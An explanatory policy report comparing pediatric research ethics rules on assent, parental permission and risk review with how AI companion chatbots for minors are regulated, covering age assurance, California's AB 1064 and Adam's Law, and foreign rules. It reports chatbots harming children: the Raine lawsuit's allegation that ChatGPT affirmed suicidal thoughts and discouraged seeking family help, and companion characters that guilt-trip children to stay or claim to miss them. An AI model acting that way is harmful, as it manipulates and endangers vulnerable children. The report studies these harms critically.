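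The study's risk category determines whether one parent or both must agree. The board can waive permission if asking parents is not a reasonable way to protect the children, for example when the parents have abused or neglected them. It must then provide another protection, such as an advocate for the child.

### At what age can a child decide?

The regulations set no age for assent. *Child's assent in research* (Waligora, Dranseika and Piasecki, 2014) traces the common threshold of 7 to the National Commission. The American Academy of Pediatrics supported it until 2010, and some boards still use it. The *Research Involving Children Checklist* (2025) from UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, says researchers generally need assent from children aged 7 and older.

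Researchers do not apply this convention consistently. *Operationalization of assent for research participation in pre-adolescent children* (Cayouette, O'Hearn and colleagues, 2022) examined 79 studies that had enrolled children. Only 28 gave a minimum age for assent, which ranged from 5 to 13. Seven was the most common, but few of the studies justified the age they used.

Seven seems early if assent requires a good understanding of the study. In one experiment that Waligora and colleagues describe, most 5- and 6-year-olds could explain reasonably well what would happen to them, but only 10% understood why the researchers were doing the study. In another, 64% of 6- to 9-year-olds could describe the risks of a study reasonably well, but only 24% could define "research."

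In *Assent in paediatric research* (2006), Wendler argues for an assent threshold of about age 14. He thinks assent is meant to let children make their own decisions once they are able to, so researchers should require it only from children who can understand the study. He would still respect sustained dissent from a child of any age, because it helps protect her from harm. For example, if a 5-year-old kept pulling her arm away from a needle, her objection would count even if she didn't understand the study.

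People disagree partly about how much understanding is enough. A 1982 study by Weithorn and Campbell tested 96 people aged 9 to 21 on medical decisions. The 14-year-olds reasoned about treatments roughly as well as adults, according to *Principlism and contemporary ethical considerations for providers of transgender health care*. But Weithorn and Campbell also concluded that 9-year-olds could "participate meaningfully" in decisions about their care. The same data could therefore support giving children a say at 9 and letting them decide as adults do at 14.

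Wendler proposed the age of 14 only until researchers could assess children individually. In *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research*, Hein, Troost and colleagues (2014) tested a way to do this, a structured interview adapted from one for adults. It assesses whether a child understands the study, appreciates how it would affect her, can reason about it and can express a choice. The participants were 161 patients aged 6 to 18 at Dutch hospitals, all eligible for real studies.

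The interview classified 100 of the 161 children as competent and 61 as not competent. Children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, and those older than 11.2 probably were. The best single cutoff was 10.4 years. In this sample, it would have excluded about 19 of the 100 competent children and let in about 10 of the other 61.

Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015), in *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, proposed requiring both the child and her parents to consent from age 12, and assessing children between 10 and 12 individually. They also wanted other researchers to repeat the work on a new sample.

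The interview's results do not always match expert judgment. *Medical staff's sense of awareness of informed consent for adolescent cancer patients* mentions a study of 12 children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or oppositional defiant disorder. Clinicians considered all of them competent, but the interview classified none of them as competent. In a pilot study of genetic testing, *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, a related interview classified 16 of 17 children as competent, while experts considered 12 competent.

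Even if a cutoff age of 11.2 is about right for medical research, it may be too low for a companion chatbot. Hein and colleagues distinguish calm decisions from ones made under stress or strong emotion, when children reason less carefully. A child deciding about a hospital study usually has time to think and a parent to talk to, unlike a 12-year-old who downloads a companion chatbot at midnight after losing a friend.

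### What AI companies ask for instead

AI companies mostly rely on four methods, none of which was designed to establish assent and permission in the research sense.

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Someone tapped "agree" | Whether the child understood, and whether a parent knows |
| Parental consent under US privacy law, for children under 13 | Someone who is probably a parent agreed to the collection of data | The child's own agreement, and risks unrelated to data |
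| Linked parent account | An adult and a teen connected their accounts | Whether either of them understands the product's risks |
| Age assurance | The user is probably above or below a certain age | Anyone's agreement |

Terms of service are the weakest of these. OpenAI's terms, for example, have required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but a teen can accept them without involving a parent. The gap between teens' and parents' answers in the Pew survey implies that at least about a fifth of the teens who used chatbots had a parent who did not report that use. Those parents probably could not have given meaningful permission.

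The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law from 1998, is stricter. A company that runs an online service for children under 13, or knows that a user is under 13, must generally get "verifiable" consent from a parent before collecting the child's personal information. The parent might sign a form, make a card payment or show identification. Parents can later review the data, have the company delete it and refuse further collection.

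But COPPA is a privacy law. A father who consents under it agrees to the collection of his 10-year-old's data. The company doesn't have to tell him how often its chatbot misses signs of a crisis, or ask the child anything. One parent's consent is enough however risky the product is, and the requirement ends when the child turns 13. A company with a general-purpose chatbot can also set a minimum age of 13 and never learn that some of its users are younger.

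Linked accounts give parents a continuing role. When OpenAI introduced them in September 2025, a parent could set quiet hours and turn off ChatGPT's memory, but normally couldn't read the conversations. The teen had to accept the link and could end it later, but OpenAI would then notify the parent. California's Adam's Law (2026) also includes parental defaults, and its main duties for companion chatbots start in July 2027.

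A linked account is probably the closest of the four to research permission, because both the parent and the child have to act. If the parent doesn't have to act, the company is relying on what SACHRP calls "passive consent," in which researchers send a form home and treat silence as a yes, and which SACHRP says does not count as permission. By the same standard, a parent who never opens an email about a teen account has not agreed to it.

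Age assurance has to come first, because a company that can't tell which users are minors doesn't know whose parents to ask. Some systems estimate age from a user's conversations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one and tested it on Chinese dialogues in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*. If a conversation contains too little evidence, their system classifies the user as not a minor. They acknowledge that this result "does not verify adulthood." A company that treated it as proof of age would give the adult product to any child who revealed little about herself.

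Age estimation would also mistake many adults for minors. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users are minors, and the system correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, it would flag 90 minors and 90 adults as minors, so half the people asked to get a parent's permission would be adults.

Inferring age from conversations also delays the request for a parent's permission, because the child has to use the product before the system can estimate her age. This delay hardly matters for a math tutor. It matters more for a companion chatbot, where the company could put every user of unknown age in the more protective version until it can better estimate their age.

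### Agreeing to something nobody can fully describe

HHS suggests that researchers explaining a study to younger children concentrate on what taking part will be like, including how long it will take and whether it will hurt. This is easy to do for a blood draw, but a company can't list a chatbot's replies in advance because they depend on what the child types.

A child may still be able to assent to using an AI product when the company can't list every risk. Researchers who test a new drug can't list every side effect either, so they describe the known risks and explain that there may be others. An AI company could do the same, using its test results to describe the known risks. A 10-year-old can probably understand a warning such as "This chatbot sometimes doesn't notice when you are very upset."

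It is harder to explain why a product behaves as it does than what it does. Like the young children who knew what would happen in a study but not why, a child may know that Juno, the friend persona in the hypothetical math app, messages her every evening but not realize that the app's maker benefits when she replies.

The product can also contradict the explanation the child was given. If the sign-up screen says that Juno is a computer program with no feelings, and Juno writes "I missed you today" a week later, the message is likely to make the stronger impression. Reviewers should check the product's behavior against whatever the company tells children about it. If the two conflict, the company should change the product, because a child can't give informed agreement based on a false description.

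### When the relationship changes

HHS regards consent as a process that continues throughout a study. *Why children's research assent matters* (Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues, 2026) describes assent from children with cancer the same way. It recommends that researchers keep talking with each child, because her willingness may change and she may have new concerns as she understands more.

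The same need arises with chatbots, often without anyone noticing. Suppose a 13-year-old starts using a chatbot for homework in September. By December she is telling it about her parents' divorce, and it stores what she says. She agreed to use it for homework, but nobody has asked whether she agrees to this new use.

The natural time to ask again is when the use changes, for example before the chatbot starts to store personal details. A monthly reminder would be simpler to build, but people would probably tap through it without reading it.

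Later assent may be less free than the first. By December, saying no could mean losing the only "person" who knows about the divorce. In September she was in a better position to decide how much she wanted to talk to a chatbot at night. The company could let her set limits when she signs up, then let her tighten them quickly but delay any loosening. A request to extend her hours might take effect the next day, when she has had time to think.

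HHS does not treat a parent's permission and a child's assent as equivalent to an adult's consent, so researchers must normally get a participant's own consent when she comes of age, even if they are only analyzing old data that can still identify her. A company could similarly ask users when they turn 18 whether it may keep the conversations they had as children.

### Leaving without a penalty

Research participants can withdraw at any time without losing anything else they are entitled to. A child can also delete a companion chatbot whenever she wants, but the company can make this unpleasant. The app might show messages from the character pleading with her to stay, or she might lose months of saved conversations.

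Children may be especially susceptible to a character that sounds hurt when they say goodbye. Weisleder (2020) notes in *Helping Them Decide* that young children like to please adults and fear disappointing them, so they may put up with some distress in a study instead of objecting. A company that designs a character to sound hurt is taking advantage of the same tendency, so a child's continued use is poor evidence that she still wants to use the product.

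Reviewers could fairly easily test whether a child is free to stop using a chatbot. They could have testers play children who say goodbye in 100 conversations, then count how often the chatbot pleads, tries to make them feel guilty or offers them something to stay. They could also time how long it takes to cancel the account and check whether a child can take her saved stories with her.

Wendler's point about dissent is useful for products aimed at children too young to assent. If a 4-year-old repeatedly shuts a talking bear in the closet, that is a fairly clear sign of dissent, and the bear should not call out to her from inside.

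### Teens who won't ask a parent

SACHRP gives three examples of studies of teenagers where a board might reasonably waive parental permission. The first is a study of gay and lesbian students who haven't told their families. The second is a study of teens in a support group for relatives of alcoholics. If a teen's only parent is the alcoholic, that parent may be unable to decide in the teen's interest. The third is a study of birth control among girls at a clinic that state law lets them visit without a parent's permission.

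The committee would allow a waiver of parental permission if telling parents might harm the child or if the parent has a conflict of interest. It would also allow one for adolescents who are able to consent and choose freely, if the study is important to public health and its procedures are consistent with state law. In every case the board must provide some other protection. SACHRP did not want boards to waive permission just because the participants were teenagers.

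Researchers don't always justify waiving parental permission. *Missing assent* reviewed 65 HIV studies involving young men who have sex with men, including some under 18. Eighteen of the studies reported a waiver, but only two justified it.

A rule that every minor needs a parent's permission would also stop a 15-year-old from asking a chatbot for advice about her father's drinking. Following SACHRP's reasoning, a regulator might let her use a mental health chatbot without permission if state law already lets her see a counselor alone, and if a school nurse or someone similar checks on her. The case for letting her use a companion chatbot without permission would be much weaker, because it offers no established care that she could otherwise get on her own.

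Parental alerts are based on the opposite assumption. OpenAI's linked accounts, for example, included a system to notify parents when a teen seemed to be in acute distress. This is surely right in many emergencies, because a parent can lock up the pills, stay with the teen and drive her to a hospital, which a chatbot can't do. Researchers also don't promise teens complete secrecy when a life is in danger.

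Relying on parents is difficult because a parent may be part of the problem. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people, and showed them chatbot replies to invented situations. One reply told a child without enough food to talk to a parent. A practitioner objected that if the parent's addiction was the cause, this "might be a really bad thing." Another thought that warning children that school staff have to report abuse would scare them away from seeking help.

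These are professional opinions about short, artificial exchanges, and they concern advice the child could ignore. She has no such choice with an automatic alert, which makes the worry more serious.

A research board that waives parental permission considers a particular group of teens before the study starts, and it must find another way to protect them. A company's alert system has to estimate during a conversation whether a parent is likely to help, with almost no information about that parent.

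A reasonable compromise would be to alert parents by default only when a teen's life seems to be in danger, and to tell her when she signs up what would trigger an alert. If she has said she is afraid of her parents, the company could contact another adult she has named, such as an aunt or a school counselor. A trained person should review those cases before anyone contacts the family.

Anyone evaluating parental alerts should also count the teens who stop confiding in the chatbot because of them. Suppose 100 teens would have told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, but 40 keep quiet after learning that it might alert their parents. Even if the alerts worked perfectly for the other 60, the company would know nothing about the 40. Some of them may have told a friend or a doctor instead, but others may have told nobody.

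### What usable assent might look like

An explanation for a 10-year-old could be this short: "This is a computer program. It can be wrong. It has no feelings, even when it sounds like it does. The company keeps what you type. You can stop whenever you like, and nothing bad will happen." A parent would need more detail, including the results of safety tests.

The company would then have to find out whether children understand the explanation. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues recommend the "teach-back" method, in which a child repeats the information in her own words and the researcher corrects any mistakes. The full competence interview takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *Key factors in children's competence to consent to clinical research*. Interviewing a million children would take at least 250,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 125 people. The company could more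 realistically test the explanation on a few hundred children, revise it until most of them understand it, and ask each new user two or three questions.

Children should also be able to agree to some features and refuse others. A child might want hints from the math app but no evening messages. If the company requires her to accept the messages to get the hints, her agreement is weak evidence that she wants the messages.

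Some evidence suggests that a better process improves understanding. Weisleder describes an experiment that randomly assigned 64 pairs of parents and children to learn about an asthma trial either together or separately. Children who learned separately asked more questions and remembered more. In another study, a multimedia presentation helped children understand two medical procedures better than a standard assent form did.

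A third study tested a comic book with 20 children aged 7 to 12, and most rated its content very good or excellent. This is weaker evidence because children can like a comic without understanding the study it describes.

These were small studies about medical research, and better recall doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions or less harm. There appears to be no trial of an assent process for a chatbot, though one would be fairly cheap to run. A company could randomly assign 12-year-olds to see either its usual sign-up screen or a short explanation with questions, then test their understanding a week later. After three months, researchers could ask the children whether they had wanted to stop or cut back, and whether they had managed to.

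Companies might not do any of this unless someone makes them. Even in research, where asking children is an established norm, adults often skip it. Waligora and colleagues describe a genetic study of asthma in Polish schools. Afterward, 706 children aged 6 to 14 filled in a questionnaire about taking part, and 42% said nobody had asked for their opinion.

### Why agreement can't excuse a high risk

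Research rules limit risk in addition to requiring assent and permission, according to *Children*, a summary by OHRP, the HHS office that oversees those rules. Under the same approach, even excellent assent and permission would not leave families free to accept an AI product that exceeded the risk limits.

Parents' authority to decide for a child depends on using it for her good. *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings* argues that a parent's consent is probably not valid if it goes against the child's interests, for example because the family wants the payment. A free phone plan offered with a risky chatbot could tempt a parent in the same way. Even well-meaning parents usually know much less about the risks of a companion chatbot than about the risks of skiing.

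The child's assent isn't a sufficient safeguard either. Spriggs (2023), in *Children and bioethics*, argues that assent shows respect for a child but should not be relied on to protect her. Spriggs also distinguishes competence from the authority to decide. A 14-year-old may fully understand a decision, and there can still be good reasons not to leave it to her alone.

If Hein's results are right, many 14-year-olds decide about as well as adults, who are allowed to accept substantial risks in research. This is a fair challenge to strict limits for older teens. But good decision-making at 14 is not much of an argument for removing outside safety checks, because adults get them too. Boards review the risks of studies on adults, and adults who buy a car don't have to inspect the brakes themselves.

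Letting agreement offset risk would also give companies a bad incentive. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of the children who use it each year. The company could make the chatbot safer or make its permission screen more persuasive. If permission were enough, changing the screen would often be the cheaper way to meet the requirement, and the risk would still be 1 in 1,000. Parents with little time to read about the product would be the easiest to persuade.

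A parent's permission and a child's assent are still valuable for products that are safe enough, because families want different things. A mother who has read that a companion chatbot is low-risk may not want her son to confide in it. Either she or her son can refuse without proving that it is dangerous.

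## What must companies already show before releasing AI to minors?

No legislature appears to have adopted the pediatric research categories for AI. The closest equivalent was an early version of California's Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act (AB 1064) in 2025. The governor vetoed a much narrower version of the bill, and in 2026 California took a different approach with Adam's Law.

### A bill with four risk levels

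AGORA's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act April 2025* (2025) archives the early text of the bill, which covered any AI system that children were highly likely to use, as well as systems that processed children's personal information or were applied directly to children. A new nine-member state board, made up mostly of experts in fields such as AI, education and ethics, would have written rules by 2028 for classifying these products.

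The rules would have assigned each product to one of four levels. The level had to depend on how likely and how severe the product's foreseeable harms were, weighed against its expected benefits.

| Risk level | Test | Examples named in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | The harms likely outweigh the benefits | A companion chatbot that could foreseeably cause a harmful emotional attachment |
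| High | The benefits may outweigh the harms | Software that evaluates children's learning or targets advertisements at them |
| Moderate | The benefits reasonably outweigh the harms | None |
| Low | The product has few foreseeable harms, if any | None |

Developers would have had to keep children away from prohibited products and assess high-risk ones before and after release. They would also have had to register every product, label it with its risk level and submit to independent audits.

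The math app with the friend persona Juno shows how the levels would have worked. Its hints alone might have been low or moderate risk. If the app also evaluated what each child had learned, it would probably have been high risk, even if the evaluation was harmless. Messages such as "Juno misses you!" could have made the whole app prohibited if they could foreseeably cause a harmful attachment, so the company would have had a strong reason to remove them. The bill would have prevented much of the abuse that component analysis prevents, at least for the features the bill named, because a company couldn't have used good algebra hints to excuse those features.

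For other features, the bill was weaker than Subpart D. It let developers count a product's "anticipated benefits" even if those benefits did not go to the child. For example, software that watches students for cheating mainly benefits schools, and a developer could have counted that benefit. The bill also did not require a comparison with safer alternatives.

Under the bill, a developer would have initially classified its own product using the board's criteria and sent its assessment to the board. In research, the IRB assigns the category. The board could have let a developer correct an honest mistake, but by then children might already have been using the product.

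According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the bill was modeled on the European Union's AI Act, which also has four risk levels. The bill's resemblance to pediatric research rules is probably a coincidence.

### Why the levels disappeared

By late May 2025, the bill no longer included the board or the risk levels. The version analyzed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) instead banned developers from making certain products for children. The list of banned products was much the same as the one in the old prohibited level.

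The main reason for narrowing the bill was probably money. CCIA's *Floor Alert* (2025), from a technology trade association, mentions amendments in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost the state. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) includes a later statement from the bill's supporters that its author had narrowed it because of California's "current fiscal challenges." It adds that later Senate amendments removed provisions opponents had objected to. Neither explanation implies that legislators thought risk levels were a bad idea.

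The Senate narrowed the bill again on September 5. According to the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), the bill now applied only to companion chatbots and no longer restricted training on children's information. Under the final text, a company could not offer a companion chatbot to a minor unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behavior, including encouraging self-harm and putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety.

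Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He supported its aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally ban minors from using these products. He also argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, blamed a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign for the veto.

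Newsom had a point about the wording. Read literally, "not foreseeably capable" is stricter than minimal risk. A blood draw can foreseeably make a child faint, but most of the IRB chairs surveyed by Shah and colleagues considered it minimal risk, presumably because serious harm is so unlikely. No company could show that a system capable of writing almost anything will never encourage disordered eating, but it could show that this happens in fewer than, say, 1 in 100,000 test conversations. A limit on probability would have answered much of his objection, although a court might also have read "foreseeably" less strictly.

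His argument about education is weaker for products built around friendship or romance, because a teen can learn how AI works from a chatbot that doesn't simulate affection. But the bill's definition also included general-purpose chatbots that simulate lasting relationships, so he had reason to worry that students would lose useful products.

### The Raine case

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) summarizes his parents' allegations in their lawsuit against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT affirmed his thoughts of suicide, discouraged him from asking his family for help, and advised him at length on methods.

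OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 response to the family's lawsuit, the company attributed his death to misuse of ChatGPT and said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Those referrals would not disprove the family's account, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still say dangerous things in other messages. Anyone testing a chatbot for safety should therefore read whole conversations instead of only counting referrals.

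In early 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They halted it after child safety advocates and other groups argued that the legislature should handle the issue. Legislators then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119, which became Adam's Law. The bill passed 39 to 0 in the final Senate vote and 64 to 4 in the final Assembly vote, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

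### What Adam's Law requires before release

The final text became law on September 10, 2026, according to CalMatters (2026), a news organization that publishes California bills. From July 1, 2027, a company that lets minors use a companion chatbot must complete a written risk assessment before releasing a new chatbot of this kind in California. The requirement also applies to updates that count as substantial modifications.

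The assessment covers four kinds of harm that a child's use of the chatbot might cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- illegal discrimination

Adam's Law defines psychological harm more narrowly than the research standard does. Subpart D counts discomfort as well as harm, so a reviewer would consider even brief distress. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot that made many teens slightly lonelier might not cause a covered harm.

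The phrase "reasonable child" could also exclude some harms to unusually vulnerable children. Suppose a chatbot gives dieting tips that most girls would ignore but that distress a girl recovering from an eating disorder. Her distress might not count if a reasonable child would not have felt it. Any resulting physical illness could still count, because physical harm only has to be reasonably foreseeable.

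The company must summarize the results of any evaluations of each harm and describe its methods. If it used only public benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run, it must explain why it did nothing else. It must also take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" any risk the assessment identifies.

The company does not have to send the assessment to a regulator or wait for approval. A company that bars minors can skip the assessment, but it must still either determine users' ages or apply the child protections to everyone. It must also describe publicly how it complies.

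### An assessment without a risk limit

The June 2026 draft would have brought the law closer to Subpart D by requiring companies to assess how likely each covered harm was and how the risks differed by age. The final law does not explicitly require either assessment. A company could report that its chatbot failed 3% of a set of safety tests without estimating how many children the chatbot would harm.

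A later draft would have required companies to ensure their companion chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of a covered harm to minors. The final law has no such duty. The phrase is vague, but it would have allowed prosecutors to challenge a product that was too dangerous even if the company had completed all the paperwork.

If a mitigation requirement sets no limit on the remaining risk, a riskier product can comply while a safer one doesn't. Suppose one company estimates that its chatbot would seriously harm 200 in a million child users each year, and it reduces that to 120 by adopting every reasonable safeguard. Another company's chatbot would seriously harm only 10 in a million, but the company didn't add a cheap filter that would have cut this to 5. The first company seems to have met the requirement, and the second may have violated it.

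An IRB would ask whether a risk of 120 in a million was more than minimal and, if so, whether the chatbot helped its users enough to justify it. Adam's Law doesn't require the company to answer either question.

The assessment is still useful because a company that has to look for risks will probably find and fix some of them. The written record may also matter later, since prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. With 100,000 affected children, even the lower penalty could reach $500 million. A court might also decide that the only reasonable way to mitigate a very serious risk is to withhold the chatbot from minors, but the law doesn't specify when a risk requires that.

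### Default settings and barred behaviors

The law is much more specific about design. By default, a companion chatbot must not send a child push notifications or carry information from old conversations into new ones, and it must limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if the child has no linked parent account. Users aged 16 and 17 can return to saved conversations if the company does not use those conversations to build lasting profiles.

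The company must also take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior toward children. Some are obvious, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversations. Others are specific to companion chatbots:

- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in the child
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
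- discouraging the child from telling an appropriate adult about health or safety concerns

The main change from the bill that Newsom vetoed is that Adam's Law requires "reasonable measures," so a company does not violate it just because its chatbot is capable of saying something harmful. The disadvantage is that the law sets no maximum failure rate, so companies and courts will have to decide what is reasonable.

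If the law applied to the math app, it would restrict most of Juno's risky features without anyone having to score them. The evening messages and the memory of the child's personal life would be off unless a parent turned them on. The app might still remember her math mistakes, because the law makes an exception for educational settings. Juno could keep its name and face, but the company would have to try to stop it from claiming to miss her.

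The law restricts training on children's chats more than research rules do. A company can use personal information from a child's conversations only as needed to provide the service the child requested, protect safety and security, or meet legal obligations. Training a future product on that information would probably break this rule even if the risk to the child were minimal.

Fixed rules like these are easier to check than a judgment about benefit and risk, but they mostly cover dangers that legislators already knew about. A chatbot could meet every rule and still gradually make a teen less interested in her friends. The two-hour limit also applies to each company separately, so a teen could spend two hours with one company's chatbot and two more with another's.

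Adam's Law does not require companies to show that a chatbot benefits children, with one partial exception. A companion chatbot may try to diagnose or treat a child only if that is its purpose and it falls under FDA medical device rules and the federal health privacy law. A chatbot for treating teenage depression therefore goes to the FDA, which already weighs benefits against risks. A company that sells a companion chatbot as entertainment needs no evidence that it relieves loneliness.

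Families can sue if a violation of this law's rules on crisis response, default settings or barred behavior causes actual harm. Only public prosecutors can use the law to challenge a careless risk assessment.

### Who audits the companies

The legislature wrote two versions of the audit section because it had not yet settled a separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405. The first version applies only if AB 1405 takes effect by January 1, 2027, and the second only if it does not. AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). California laws from a regular session normally take effect the following January 1, so the first version should apply.

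The two versions have the same schedule, but the one that should apply leaves out several rules about auditors. The other would have barred companies from hiring auditors in which they had a financial interest and required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. AB 1405 has its own independence rules for registered auditors and requires a signed statement that the audit followed them. But auditors do not have to register until 2029, so some early audits may not be subject to those rules.

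Companies must have chatbots already on the market audited for the first time by January 1, 2029, a year and a half after the risk assessments begin. From then on, they must have any new companion chatbot audited before its first public release. Audits repeat every two years, and some modifications require one sooner. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, although a small company's chatbot can be just as dangerous to each child who uses it.

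Before release, an auditor reports whether the company has followed policies that comply with the law, including how it tested its safeguards. Unlike an IRB, the auditor does not decide whether the remaining risk is low enough, and nothing in the audit section blocks a release after a poor report. The state attorney general receives a summary and can request the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary.

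### Common Sense Media's ratings

Common Sense Media publishes risk ratings of AI products for families. The ratings have five levels, from minimal to unacceptable, so they resemble the research categories more than anything in Adam's Law does. They also include a numerical minimum, which the law lacks. A chatbot should detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, such as a teen saying that she wants to die.

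Testing a minimum like this takes little data. If a chatbot detects all of 59 independent test disclosures, the tester can be 95% confident that its true detection rate is above 95%. Showing that a chatbot rarely causes deaths would take far more.

The minimum is also high compared with how AI products performed in 2025. In a test by Brewster and colleagues, which used a somewhat different measure, even general assistants scored below 95%, and companion chatbots scored far lower.

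But a minimum detection rate doesn't set a limit on the risk to children. A chatbot that missed 5% of crises would seriously harm between 0.05 and 5 users in a million each year, under the earlier guesses about how common crises are and how often a missed one leads to serious harm. The minimum also covers only clear disclosures, so a chatbot could meet it and still miss a euphemism like the one in Clark's test.

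Common Sense Media's ratings aren't binding, so a company can keep offering a product to children after getting the worst rating. The nonprofit relies on donations, foundation grants and business partnerships, and it has worked with OpenAI, whose products it rates. These ties don't show that its ratings are biased, but an IRB member with a conflicting interest in a study could not take part in reviewing it.

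### Federal and foreign rules

The federal GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18, without assessing each product's risk. It would also require companies to verify the age of every chatbot user. A ban is simpler to enforce than a risk limit, but it applies equally to carefully and carelessly designed products. Even if a good trial showed that a companion chatbot helped lonely teens, companies could not offer it to them under supervision.

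Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in a way that materially distorts their behavior and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A manipulative companion chatbot might fall under this ban, but someone would have to show that significant harm was reasonably likely. In research on children, by contrast, researchers must satisfy a review board before they begin. The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which is useful but gives little information about their risks.

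Australia regulates mainly by content. Industry codes that its online safety regulator registered in September 2025 took effect for companion chatbots in March 2026. They require companies to protect minors from sexual material and content that promotes self-harm, and to check ages on riskier services. These rules address the most obvious dangers, but a chatbot can foster dependence without producing prohibited content.

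Draft rules on human-like AI, issued by China's internet regulator in December 2025, would give parents a larger role. Companies would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. They would also have to carry out a security assessment once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, whereas Subpart D requires review before any child takes part in a study.

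The table compares these schemes with Subpart D. Only the early version of AB 1064 weighs benefits against risks for AI products in general, and none of the schemes requires the child's assent to using the product.

| Scheme | Who classifies the product or study? | What is the limit? | Does benefit count? | Does the child have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpart D | An IRB | Minimal risk, unless the study may benefit the child enough or meets the conditions of another category | Yes, mainly benefit to the child | Usually, through assent |
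| AB 1064, April 2025 version | The developer, using a state board's criteria | The harms must not be likely to outweigh the benefits | Yes, including benefit to others | Only at ages 13 to 15, about training on their data |
| Adam's Law | Nobody; the company assesses the risks without assigning a level | No overall limit, but fixed defaults and barred behaviors | No, except through FDA rules for treatment | No |
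| Common Sense Media's ratings | Common Sense Media | None that is binding | The levels describe risk | No |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Congress, by type of product | No AI companions for minors | No | No |
| EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability | Legislators, by type of practice | No exploitation of age that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm | No | No |
| Australia's codes | The company, under registered codes | Minors must not get certain harmful content | No | No |
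| China's 2025 draft | The regulator, by type of service | No emotional companionship without a guardian's consent | No | No, the guardian decides |

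## What happens to an approval when the product changes?

An IRB approves a study as described in its written plan, or protocol. An AI product is less stable than a protocol. A chatbot that reviewers tested in March may run on a different model by June, and it may respond less safely to a child's two-hundredth message than to her first.

### How research handles change

Researchers need permission to change a study, even to improve it. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires them to report proposed changes promptly and follow the approved plan until the board has reviewed the changes. Michigan State University applies this to changes in non-exempt research "no matter how minor." Johns Hopkins Medicine's *103.9 Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025) also counts a revised consent form as a change.

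The board's chair or one experienced reviewer can approve small changes without a full meeting, but only the full board can reject one.

The one exception is for emergencies. If a drug dose is making children faint, the researchers can lower it immediately and tell the board afterwards. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to Eliminate an Apparent Immediate Hazard to Subjects* gives them 5 business days to report the change if the study is of an investigational device and 14 otherwise.

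Boards also recheck studies that haven't changed. Riskier studies get a continuing review at least once a year. Since the 2018 revision, studies that qualify for the quicker form of review usually don't need continuing review. A board can ask someone other than the researchers to confirm that nothing important has changed. It must also have procedures for promptly reporting unexpected problems to federal officials.

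Large or risky trials often also have a data monitoring committee of independent experts who review the results as they come in. The committee can advise the sponsor to stop early if the treatment is harming people or has already been shown to work. Its members usually agree on the stopping rules in advance, because frequent checking produces false alarms. If they test an ineffective treatment five times at the usual 5% significance level, they have about a 14% chance of finding an effect at least once.

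### Four ways a chatbot changes

Most of these rules assume that a study changes only when somebody decides to change it. That is true of some changes to a chatbot but not all of them:

- **A new model.** The company replaces the system that writes the replies, which can alter almost any behavior.
- **New instructions or filters.** The model stays the same, but the company rewrites its hidden instructions, adjusts the software that screens messages, or adds a button.
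- **Memory.** The chatbot stores what one child tells it, and its replies to her gradually diverge from its replies to everyone else.
- **Drift within a conversation.** The chatbot follows its safety training at first and less reliably after a hundred messages.

An amendment rule could cover new models, instructions and filters, because the company has to release them. But the product also changes without a release as it accumulates memory and drifts during long conversations, so children end up using slightly different versions of it. Reviewers would therefore have to test for these changes before approval, for example with test accounts that have weeks of history and conversations that run for hours.

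It can even be unclear which version a child is using. In one test of ChatGPT for Teens, a tester played a child who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation with a prompt to choose between two replies, because OpenAI was collecting feedback on a new version. A real child in that crisis would have been using two versions at once.

### The GPT-4o update

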